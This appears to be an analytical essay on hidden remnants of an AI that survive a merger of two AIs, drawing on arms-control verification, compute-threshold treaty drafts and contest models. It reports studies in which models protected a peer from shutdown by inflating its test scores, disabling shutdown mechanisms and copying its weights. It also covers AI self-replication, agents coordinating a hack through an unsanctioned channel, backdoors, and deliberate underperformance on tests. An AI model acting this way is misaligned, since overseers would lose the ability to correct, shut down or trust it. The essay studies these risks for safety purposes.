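A remnant can do harm only if it survives and regains use of some equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on simplified versions of the tasks this would involve, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, and that by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

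AISI considered models unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. However, AISI's results are more than a year old, and Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that models copied themselves across vulnerable test machines without human help.

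These tests measure what models can do when asked. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave eight models routine work that would lead to the shutdown of another AI if they did it properly. In one test, a model had to delete files from a server, including another AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, but all eight sometimes did. They inflated its test scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. The rate reached 99% in some conditions, and it was higher when the two AIs had a history of working well together.

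The results varied a good deal between models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights in up to 97% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused work that would get the other AI shut down, calling it unethical.

It is less clear why the models behave this way. Google DeepMind had found that earlier cases of AIs resisting shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the task was. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suggest that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, or may be imitating the protective behaviour of people in their training data. Yujin Potter replied that the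 name for the behaviour describes an outcome, not a motive.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size, since one model's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. The models protected the human about as much, so they don't seem to have a special loyalty to other AIs.

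The study suggests that a merger could leave a remnant of A even if A never wanted one. A large AI would probably delegate much of its deletion to lesser programs, and some of those might be AIs with the same tendency as the models in the study. One of them could save a copy of A against A's orders. A might prevent this by checking their work, but it can't check anything after it has shut down.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

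This evidence makes it more believable that a remnant would exist, but it is much weaker evidence of what the remnant could do against S. No AI in these tests or in the Hugging Face incident had to hide from a far more capable AI that controlled nearly all the world's computers and was looking for it. A model that can install a copy on a poorly defended test machine might not last an hour on a machine that S designed.

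### What a strong successor could repair

The best reply in defense of dominance is that S can reduce the world's vulnerabilities. Bostrom acknowledges that a vulnerability can close, for example when someone develops an affordable way to stop attacks that exploit it from doing unacceptable damage. An attack may require only a fixed minimum of ability at any given moment, but S could raise that minimum until no remnant can reach it.

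Computer security shows how this might work. Berkeley RDI, the group behind the peer-preservation study, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. But its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) also reports that Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and gave companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services early access to the model. If defenders have the strongest model first, they can repair a flaw before a weaker model finds it. Today they also have to persuade millions of people to install the repair, whereas S would own almost all the computers and could replace the software itself.

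Physical attacks are harder to rule out this way. S can't change how much energy a nuclear explosion releases, and Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against one. S could still keep track of all the plutonium and enriched uranium it received, since a bomb needs kilograms of one or the other. It could also spread out whatever it most needs to protect, and watch for new diseases. But the agreed goals may limit what it can do. If B wants people to live freely in open cities, S can't protect them by moving everyone into sealed shelters. A remnant could also attack before S had finished the repairs.

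When destruction takes few resources, the alternatives to merging are also worse. If a remnant with one unit could ruin half the world, A could do the same with 100 units, either in a war or as a hostile neighbour. The earlier values of 80 for a war and 95 for a truce would then be too high, and B might do better to merge despite the danger. A truce still has one advantage over a merger, because B knows where A is and can strike back, which gives A a reason not to attack.

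## The case for checking only what could matter

B could also tolerate small remnants of A and search only for those able to do unacceptable harm, rather than try to prove that A kept nothing. The line between the two is the significance threshold. A copy of A on a drive would probably fall below it, while a copy with a chip factory or a stock of enriched uranium would be well above it.

Checking only for remnants large enough to be dangerous makes the search easier, because a data centre needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. The approach works only if B can reliably find every remnant above that threshold. If a remnant becomes dangerous at 1 unit and B's search can miss anything smaller than 3, a clean result is little evidence against remnants between 1 and 3 units.

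### Nitze's standard for hidden missiles

The idea comes from nuclear arms control. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. A single hidden missile would violate the treaty, but no inspector could search the entire Soviet Union.

Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, defended the treaty with a standard called effective verification. David Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the definition Nitze gave the Senate, under which the United States would detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit. This standard allows a violation to go unnoticed if it is too small to matter, and a larger one to go unnoticed for a while, as long as there is still time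 to counter it.

The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech by Nitze on why a few hidden missiles wouldn't matter. He conceded that the Soviets could hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of preventing this, and the United States didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report on his Senate testimony, he added that a hidden force would become steadily less reliable. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, told the Senate that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

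Some of this also applies to a remnant. Hidden factories and laboratories need power and repairs, which S might notice. But a copy of A needs no training exercises, and it will work as well after ten years on a drive as on the first day, as long as the drive survives.

A more important difference is that the Soviet Union openly kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The next treaty under negotiation would still have allowed each side about 6,000 warheads, and the main Soviet missile that the INF Treaty banned, the SS-20, carried three. A few hidden SS-20s would have added very little to what the Soviets could already destroy. After a merger, A has no permitted arsenal, so a remnant's weapon might be the only serious threat to whatever B cares about. B should therefore base the threshold on how much harm a remnant could do, even if the remnant's resources are trivial compared with S's.

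The INF Treaty soon tested the standard. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, another missile type that the treaty covered. The United States had not known until then that there were any in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them, and said it had done so before the treaty came into force. It destroyed the 239 SS-23s it had declared, so its declaration had left out nearly a quarter of the known total.

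The US government found that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith, but still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security by eliminating 1,846 Soviet missiles. The verification system hadn't found the 72 missiles, so any safety the United States had came from their limited importance. B would have no such protection if its search failed and the threshold was too high.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added the criterion that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. The merger needs a similar rule, because A could leave a hundred remnants, each just below the threshold, that later combine. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total of everything A hides.

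### Who decides what is significant

Critics of effective verification object that the side seeking a treaty also decides which violations would matter. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), when a US president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department prepares the formal assessment of whether it can be verified, and the Secretary of State signs it. The intelligence agencies will probably produce a separate assessment of how well they can monitor the other side, but the administration asking for approval still writes the official one.

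The judgement is also hard to make objectively. The chapter *Technology and politics* in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute says that assessing a violation is more subjective than collecting the evidence, and can't be separated from the political atmosphere. Assessments of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk differed in this way, even though critics and supporters of arms control agreed that it violated an earlier treaty limiting missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed it among the most serious of the Soviet violations, which it said were often militarily significant. Hafemeister considered it insignificant because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. Both assessments were predictable, since the Heritage Foundation was sceptical of arms control and Hafemeister had worked for Senate staff who favoured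 it.

Politics may have affected the estimates as well. A newspaper article in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech reported a dispute in the Pentagon over how many SS-20s existed. The Soviets had declared 650. According to unnamed sources, the defence secretary asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. If that is true, an official who wanted the treaty was trying to lower the number that inspectors would later use to check compliance with it.

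The government also did little to evaluate its judgement afterwards. The Senate had required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, who helped draft the requirement, found that the resulting report covered the INF Treaty's overall balance in about a fifth of a page. Officials had also removed the words "military significance" from the report's title.

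A mistaken judgement can be worse than no judgement. According to the Foreign Service Journal, people who wrongly believe a threat is gone are unlikely to develop other ways to reduce it, and a side that expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat.

B has a motive to be too optimistic, because in the original example it expects 100 units from an honest merger and 80 from a war. But B is also harmed if it sets the threshold too high, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than an official whose career depends on getting a treaty approved. B can commit to a threshold before the search begins, so that it isn't tempted to raise it after finding something.

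B should be more suspicious of what A tells it. If A plans to hide something, it will argue for a generous threshold, and it knows better than B what a copy of itself could do. B can instead work out the worst it could do itself with the same resources. If the two parents are similarly capable, the answer should be a fair guide to what a remnant of A could do, but B will underestimate the danger if A has discovered an attack that B hasn't thought of.

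### Weapons the IRA may have kept

When the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) disarmed, people accepted that it might have kept some weapons, a possibility they couldn't rule out. The IRA, which had fought for a united Ireland for 36 years, destroyed its weapons in September 2005 in front of an international commission that the British and Irish governments had set up. *IRA Disarms After 36 Years* (Arms Control Association, 2005) quotes the commissioners' finding that these weapons were "the totality of the IRA arsenal".

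Their chairman, the Canadian general John de Chastelain, was less absolute when journalists questioned him. He said, "we have no way of knowing for certain that the IRA hasn't retained arms," according to the transcript from the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (2005). He accepted that somebody might one day find some in a field.

He had several reasons to believe the IRA anyway. What he saw was consistent with the security forces' estimates, although those were wide ranges. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many sizes, which suggested that the IRA had gathered it from individuals and scattered hiding places. He had heard that members had been scouring the country for weapons. He also thought getting caught in a lie would have undermined what the IRA was trying to achieve.

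In February 2006 the Independent Monitoring Commission (2006), a separate body that reported on paramilitary groups, disclosed reports that the IRA had not handed over everything. The reports described a range of weapons and ammunition beyond what the IRA might have lost or kept for personal protection, but they didn't establish how much there was.

The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning had already looked into similar intelligence. Security sources in Northern Ireland had told it that some individuals and groups had kept arms, including handguns, but apparently not in substantial quantities. The Irish police had no intelligence that the IRA had kept anything. The decommissioning body stood by its finding, which had always allowed for a few weapons lost when their custodians died or forgotten in old hiding places. Moriarty and Keenan, in *De Chastelain disagrees with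 IMC on republican weapons*, called the divisions between the two bodies potentially damaging. Ian Paisley, who led the largest unionist party and distrusted the IRA, said the monitoring body's report was far from "a clean bill of health" (*Statement by Ian Paisley*, 2006).

In April the Independent Monitoring Commission explained why the weapons didn't change its overall view. The retained material was "not significant in comparison to what was decommissioned". Local members had kept it against the leadership's instructions, and the reports gave the Commission no reason to doubt that the leadership intended to give up terrorism. The Commission also found that the IRA would need a significant period of build-up before it could return to a military campaign.

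Only the first of these reasons is about size, and it is weak by itself. A retained gun can still kill someone, however many others were given up. De Chastelain pointed out that anyone who wanted to cause trouble could make explosives from fertiliser and sugar. The retained weapons mattered little mainly because the IRA's leaders no longer wanted a war and would have needed time to prepare for one.

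B can't rely on intentions in the same way. After the merger A has no leadership to restrain its remnants, and B worries about a remnant because it might be hostile. The need for a build-up applies better to the merger, because if a remnant would have to construct something large before doing serious harm, S may be able to notice. The monitoring body could reassure people about the IRA in this way because it kept reporting, and S would have to keep watching too.

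### A threshold of sixteen chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a threshold for AI itself. Under their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a new AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

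Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a threshold equal to the computing power of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Governments would have to make sure that every cluster above the threshold is in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Large data centres could stay where they are, but some owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips. People could keep clusters that don't exceed the threshold elsewhere, as long as they didn't combine them into a larger one or move them around to avoid monitoring.

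The drafters explain on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website why they chose 16 H100s. With optimistic but realistic settings, that many would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner could secretly do some training that needs approval but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

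The drafters also considered how hard it is to find clusters of different sizes. A site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. The drafters are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly impractical to enforce. Undeclared clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would therefore be illegal, but inspectors might often miss them.

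To close that gap, the authorities could use sales records, interview technicians and encourage whistleblowers. These methods depend on the government wanting to find the chips, and the drafters acknowledge that a state running a secret project could undermine the search. B would face the same problem because A could falsify its records.

Another danger is that people combine many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days if all 1,600 chips worked together without losing speed. Slow connections between sites would lengthen the training, perhaps by a lot. The draft bans such combinations and calls for governments to monitor chip sales, but it doesn't require them to register every chip.

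The drafters call all their numbers guesses. Sixteen is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, and the drafters say the line might have to come down to 8. Better training methods could force it lower still, because they produce a more capable AI with the same amount of computing. The agreement would restrict research into such methods, but S couldn't enforce that restriction on a remnant it hadn't found.

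The number is also unsuitable for a merger because it limits *training*, and a remnant is already trained and only needs enough chips to run. Sixteen standard H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.28 terabytes. The two-terabyte copy described earlier wouldn't fit, but storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would shrink it to one terabyte. The compressed copy might lose some ability, but it could probably run on a cluster that the treaty would leave unmonitored. B can borrow the draft's idea of a tolerated remainder, but it has to work out for itself how much A may keep.

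### How much A could hide

If A hides 5 units and B hides nothing, S has 195, which is 39 times as many. More generally, if A hides h units and S gets k times as much out of each unit as the remnant does, the capability gap is

G = k(200 − h)/h.

Suppose B wants a gap of at least 1,000, a figure used here only to show how the calculation works. Solving for h gives the most A can hide:

h = 200k/(1,000 + k).

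| How many times better S uses each unit (k) | Most A can hide (units) | Share of A's 100 units that B must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 99.0% |
| 25 | 4.9 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 18.2 | 81.8% |

If S uses resources no better than the remnant, B can tolerate A hiding only about 0.2 units. For B to tolerate 5 hidden units, S would have to use each unit about 25 times as effectively as the remnant does (1,000/39 ≈ 25.6).

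B no longer has to search for copies, but it has to account for A's resources very accurately. Suppose A has 100 units and B can estimate that total only to within 5%. A could hand over 95 units, claim that it never had more, and keep 5 without B noticing. If k is 1, that is 25 times the permitted amount. B needs to measure A's holdings precisely before the merger, using sources that A doesn't control, such as chip sales and electricity use. It also has to trace what A gave away, since A could have moved resources to a company it secretly controls.

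Whether this is feasible depends heavily on k. Suppose A's computing power amounts to a million H100s and B applies the same percentage limits to chips. With k = 1, A could hide 2,000 chips. The treaty drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips but are unsure about 1,000, and 2,000 falls between the two. With k = 25, A could hide about 49,000 chips, which would be much easier to find if they were in a single data centre. But A could spread them over thousands of small sites, so B would need reliable sales records as well as a search.

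Counting everything in the same units also has the drawback that some resources are far more dangerous than others of equal value. Syria's undeclared sarin would have been a tiny entry in such an account. B would need separate, much stricter limits for resources such as enriched uranium and equipment for making pathogens, and looser ones for warehouses and cash. A single total would still be useful as a limit on what a remnant could build or buy.

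### What a large gap cannot replace

The formula for G assumes that S controls its own 195 units. That would be false if A had built in a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets someone who knows a secret signal take control of S or disable it. A remnant with almost no resources of its own could then direct everything S owns, and making S stronger would only make the backdoor more valuable.

Testing alone can't rule out a backdoor. If the signal is a random string of 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years. B would have to examine how S works inside, which is difficult if S is a trained model with a trillion parameters. B helps build S, so it could also choose some of the chips at random from a large stock, check the training data, and insist that both parents contribute to every random choice in training.

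Most backdoors in S would open only if someone sent a signal, so they would be harmless if A left nothing behind to send it. Checking S thoroughly therefore matters more if B gives up on proof that no copy exists. Some danger would remain even with that proof, because A could set a backdoor to open by itself on a certain date.

Old keys raise a similar problem. Before the merger, A held the passwords and cryptographic keys to all its computers, bank accounts and machines, and a remnant may have copies of them. B can't confirm that A deleted every copy, but it doesn't have to, because S can change the passwords and keys so that the old ones no longer work.

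The hard part is finding every lock that needs changing. Suppose A hides only 0.2 units, which leaves S with 999 times as much, but S overlooks old keys that still open 5 units of its equipment. If the remnant takes over those 5 units, it has 5.2 and S has 194.8, so the ratio falls to about 37. Some machines may have built-in keys that nobody can change, and S would have to replace those machines. S should also assume the remnant knows everything A knew about S's security, including flaws A found but never reported.

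Finally, the parents need good evidence for k. If B believes that S uses resources 25 times as effectively, but the true figure is 5, a remnant with 5 units faces a gap of 195 instead of the 975 that B expected. Promises about S's design aren't enough, particularly from A, since A gets a looser limit if B overestimates k.

The parents could test S by giving it and A equal resources and the same tasks. But A could perform badly on purpose, which would make S look stronger than it is. B can avoid this by taking A's place in the test, since B knows whether it is really trying. B would then learn how S compares with B, but this applies to a remnant of A only as far as the two parents are alike. The tasks should include attack and defence as well as ordinary production, because S could be 25 times better at building factories and only slightly better at protecting them.

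## How large the capability gap would have to be

The gap of 1,000 that B was aiming for is arbitrary. To replace it, B has to decide how small a remnant's chance of success must be for B to ignore it, and then work out how far ahead S must be to keep the chance that small. The chance doesn't have to be zero, because searching for copies takes resources.

### When B can skip the search

Let q now be the chance that a remnant exists, P the chance that it succeeds against S, and L the share of B's proceeds from the merger that B loses if it does. Without a search, B expects to lose q × P × L. Suppose a search would find and remove a share d of all remnants at a cost C, again as a share of B's proceeds. B then expects to lose q × (1 − d) × P × L to the remnants it misses, plus C. It does better to skip the search when

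q × d × P × L < C.

For example, let q and d both be 0.5. Let L be 1, meaning that B loses everything if a remnant succeeds, and let C be 0.001, which is a tenth of a unit if B expects 100. The left side is then P/4, so B can skip the search if P is below 0.004, or one in 250. All four inputs are invented, since nobody has merged two AIs or estimated the resources such a search would use. The limit on P is proportional to C, so making C ten times larger would raise the limit to 0.04.

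C includes sensors and computing time, as well as the delay to the merger, during which the talks may collapse. B may also have to let A search B's systems in return, much as the United States would have had to admit Soviet inspectors.

The value of d should count only the remnants that S would not have caught in time, so it is easy to overstate. If S will search with both parents' resources, B's own search may remove only another 5% of remnants, and the limit on P is again 0.04. But A may hide copies less often if it expects a search. If this lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3, the search prevents more harm than the rule implies, and the limit falls to about 0.003.

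B can still merge if a remnant exceeds the limit, because the risk would have to be much larger before the war or the truce described earlier became the better choice. If P is 0.05, B should search if it can, but it should still merge if it can't. If d is close to zero, B should skip the search even if remnants are very dangerous, because searching would achieve almost nothing.

### Turning a gap into a chance of winning

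Economists use contest functions to describe how two sides' efforts affect who wins a war, a lawsuit or an election. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these. The older one comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied competitions in which people spend money to win a prize, such as a favour from the government. In Tullock's formula, the ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their efforts raised to a power, m. If S is G times as strong as the remnant, the remnant's chance of winning is

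P = 1 / (1 + G^m).

The exponent m measures how strongly superiority decides the outcome. If m is 1, the remnant's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If S is ten times as strong as the remnant, it is a hundred times as likely to win when m is 2, but only about three times as likely when m is 0.5. When m is 0, each side has an even chance regardless of strength, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty.

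| m | Gap needed for P = 0.004 | Gap needed for P = 0.04 | P when the gap is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62,000 | 576 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 249 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16 | 4.9 | 0.0001% |

A gap of 1,000 is therefore enough for the stricter target only if m is at least 0.8. Suppose A hides one unit and S has 199. If S is no more productive per unit than the remnant, the gap is 199, which is slightly too small even when m is 1. If m is 0.5, S would have to be about 312 times as productive per unit as the remnant.

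*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". A remnant that can choose how to attack will look for a poor-rewarding contest, so B should use the lowest value of m among the attacks that could do serious harm, rather than an average.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe a derivation of the formula in which each side makes random attempts and only its best one counts. If S makes 249 attempts for every one the remnant makes, the best of the 250 belongs to the remnant one time in 250. They also describe m as a measure of noise, so luck matters more than strength when m is low. This suggests that S could raise m by removing luck from the contest, for instance by ensuring that no single accident can disable it.

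Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates such functions from real wars. The most useful data cover major battles from 1600 to 1989, but military historians coded factors such as morale and leadership after they knew who had won. In one set of estimates that Jia and Skaperdas report, raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one increased the attacker's chance of victory by about 5 percentage points. Better leadership increased it by 45 points and better intelligence by 26. G is supposed to include such advantages, so counting units alone could be badly misleading.

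The attackers in those battles had on average only about 2.2 times the defenders' forces. Commanders who are outnumbered 250 to one usually surrender or run away, so B could learn little about such a gap from battles, even with perfect data. The value of m in a conflict between AIs is unknown, so the table includes three values to show how much the results depend on it.

The formula also treats the two sides alike, but attack may be easier than defence. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a version that multiplies each side's strength by a separate factor. Suppose the remnant, as the attacker, gets a factor of 10, applied after its strength is raised to the power m. The gap that S needs then rises from 249 to 2,490 if m is 1, from 16 to 50 if m is 2, and from 62,000 to about 6.2 million if m is 0.5. An attacker's advantage therefore raises the required gap much more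 when m is low, which is when superior strength counts for little.

Jia and colleagues also cover contests that can end in a draw, which lowers the chance that either side wins. A draw in this setting could be a remnant that S never finds and that never accomplishes anything, so B would have no reason to mind it.

### When the size of the lead matters

Hirshleifer's alternative replaces the ratio of the two sides' strengths with the difference between them. If X is S's strength minus the remnant's, the remnant's chance is

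P = 1 / (1 + exp(tX)),

where exp is the exponential function and t fixes how much each extra unit matters. For P to be below 0.004, tX has to exceed about 5.5. With t = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, S needs a lead of 138 units. It has 198 if it holds 199 units and the remnant holds one, so P is about 0.04%. With t = 0.02, S would need a lead of 276 units, and its 198 leave the remnant a chance of 1.9%. Hirshleifer chose these values to draw his curves, and they don't describe any real conflict.

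If Hirshleifer's formula applied, B would gain almost nothing by asking for strict limits on what A may hide. With t at 0.02, the remnant's chance falls only from 1.9% to 1.8% if A hides a thousandth of a unit instead of a whole one. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, the same change cuts it from 0.5% to 0.0005%. Growth would help S much more under Hirshleifer's formula. Doubling its holdings to about 400 units would cut the remnant's chance to 0.03%, while under the ratio formula it would only halve it.

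Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an undifferentiated battlefield with full information. The difference form tends to apply where the weaker side has refuges, where information is imperfect, and where the winner gets tired or distracted. A hidden remnant has a refuge, and S doesn't know where it is. This seems to favour the difference form, which gives even a remnant with no strength a 1.8% chance of winning.

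But "success" in Hirshleifer's paper can mean either a chance of victory or a share of the prize. He expected a defeated side to keep something because finding and seizing everything would take the victor a lot of effort. In a merger, this means a remnant would probably keep a little for itself, and B would lose very little. It doesn't mean that a copy with no equipment has a 1.8% chance of overthrowing S.

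The choice of formula also affects whether a weak side fights at all. Hirshleifer showed that one side can put no effort into fighting in equilibrium under the difference formula, but not under the ratio formula. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side's effort is about 66, while the second makes no effort and still expects 6.7% of the prize. A remnant in that position would not fight, which is the outcome B wants.

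In *Contest Success Functions*, Hwang (2009) compared the two families and warned that the choice between them can drastically change a model's properties. According to Jia and Skaperdas, he found that the ratio form fits seventeenth-century European wars. Those armies met in the open, which is much closer to the conditions Hirshleifer had in mind for the ratio form than a search for a hidden copy would be.

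### Harm without victory

A contest function describes a fight that one side wins. A remnant that only wants to wreck something doesn't have to beat S, and it may be able to try again after a failure. Let p now be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the remnant makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 63%, even though S stops an average of 999 in every 1,000 attempts. To keep the overall chance below 0.004, S would have to reduce p to about 0.000004, or one in 250,000.

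The required gap, G, depends on how quickly p falls as S gets stronger. If p is 0.1 when the two sides are equally strong and is inversely proportional to the gap, so that p = 0.1/G, the gap must be about 25,000. If p = 0.1 × G^(−0.1), a gap of a million reduces p only to 0.025, and the gap would have to be around 10⁴⁴, which is unattainable. If some attack has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of working however strong S becomes, a thousand attempts have a 1% chance of success, and no gap is large enough.

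These functions are also invented, but the last two have plausible counterparts. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable AI for predicting protein structure may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker one. According to the paper, a better AI may also have little or no advantage in a field that is approaching a ceiling on performance. Whether anyone can defend against misuse then depends on whether that field favours attack or defence. If A and B have already reached such a ceiling, S can't be much better than either of them in that field.

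The 63% is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because S can learn from failed attempts. Suppose each failure has a chance x of leading S to the remnant, after which the attempts stop. The remnant's overall chance, even with unlimited time, is

p / (p + x − px).

If p is 0.001 and S traces half of all failures, this is 0.2%, which meets B's target. If S traces one failure in a hundred, it is about 9%. S can meet the target without making any single attempt harder, as long as it traces at least a quarter of failed attempts. B should therefore want to know how well S can trace attacks as well as block them. Some attacks leave little to trace, such as one from a device that the remnant buried years ago with a timer.

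Attempts may also succeed or fail together. If all 1,000 rely on the same undiscovered flaw, and the chance that the flaw exists is 0.001, the chance of any success stays at 0.001 no matter how often the remnant tries. To benefit from repeated attempts, the remnant would have to vary them, which takes more knowledge and equipment.

S can lower p by putting several barriers in the way of each attack. If each barrier independently stops nine attempts in ten, six barriers let through one in a million, which is enough. If each stops only half, S needs 18. Each added barrier multiplies the protection, so p could fall much faster than the gap grows. But A may know of a flaw that defeats several barriers at once, and then they wouldn't be independent.

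Speed also matters for such defences. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models many attacks on a system with several layers of defence, in which defenders try to detect an intruder before it gets through. In this model, a small change in the relative speed of detection and intrusion has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can improve their relative speed by slowing down risky processes, for example by limiting transfers or requiring approval for them. Attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. S could build delays into everything that might do irreversible harm, though this would slow its own work somewhat.

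The chance of at least one success is the right measure only if one success is enough to ruin everything. If B instead loses 1% of its proceeds to each successful attack, it should add up the expected losses. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, a remnant succeeds once on average, so B loses 1% on average. Multiplying by q and d gives 0.0025, which is more than the search cost of 0.001, so B should still search. If the remnant were limited to ten attempts, the search would no longer be justified.

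### Why the ratio alone can mislead

Under Tullock's formula, each side's chance of winning stays the same if both become ten times as strong, because the ratio between them doesn't change. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that proportional increases in both sides' investment often do shift the balance, and may favor attackers at first and defenders later.

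Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a defender building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little, since the attacker can go around it, but doubling its length closes the gap. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but, partly because of the cost, didn't extend it to the border with Belgium, and the German army used the opening in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that doubling both sides' resources might well have favoured the defence.

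They found the same pattern in a model of software flaws, in which each side looks for flaws at random and the attacker can use only those the defender hasn't found. The expected number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws; if each finds five, 2.5; if each finds nine, 0.9 again; and if each finds all ten, zero.

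The attacker gains at first because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws, but it loses later as the defender finds the ones that remain. The later shift happens only if full protection of any one point stops an attack there and the defender can protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with so many that nothing gets through. If both sides keep adding missiles in the same ratio, more of the attacker's missiles reach the target.

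B's question is somewhat different, because the remnant stays small while S grows. Their models still apply, but they give very different results. Suppose S's software contains 10,000 flaws. S finds 9,000 of them and the remnant finds ten, so S has put in 900 times as much effort. A tenth of the flaws remain open to attack, so the remnant can expect one of its ten to be among them. To bring that expected number down to 0.004, S would have to find 9,996 of the 10,000. This raises the ratio of effort only from 900 to about 1,000, but almost all of the benefit comes from finding those last few flaws.

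The calculation is much more favourable for missiles. If each interceptor has an even chance of destroying a missile, S can fire eight at a single incoming missile and let it through less than 0.4% of the time. If the remnant fires 100 missiles, eight interceptors for each would let through an average of 0.4 missiles, and 15 for each would let through about 0.003. S therefore meets the target with 15 interceptors per missile, as long as it knows an attack is coming and the interceptors' misses are independent.

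The required gap could be as low as 15 for one kind of attack, but a gap of 900 is too small for another because S hasn't finished repairing its software. In both models, B learns more by checking how much of what needs protection S has protected than by comparing total resources.

The model of software flaws holds only if no new flaws appear. S will keep writing software and building machines, and if flaws appear as fast as it finds them, it never reaches the stage where defence wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the two sides find flaws independently, and noted that defenders would do better if both tended to find the same ones. S may benefit from this, since it descends partly from A and can probably predict where a copy of A would look. This advantage does not extend to flaws that A planted deliberately.

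### How the argument has fared with AI

Later researchers have applied the idea to AI in computer security, and some have found exceptions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters in practice only if defenders invest. Many companies don't, and an attacker who invests will have the advantage over them. S controls its own budget, but whatever it spends on defence can't go to A's or B's goals. The parents might therefore design S with a minimum level of defence, particularly if they disagree about risk.

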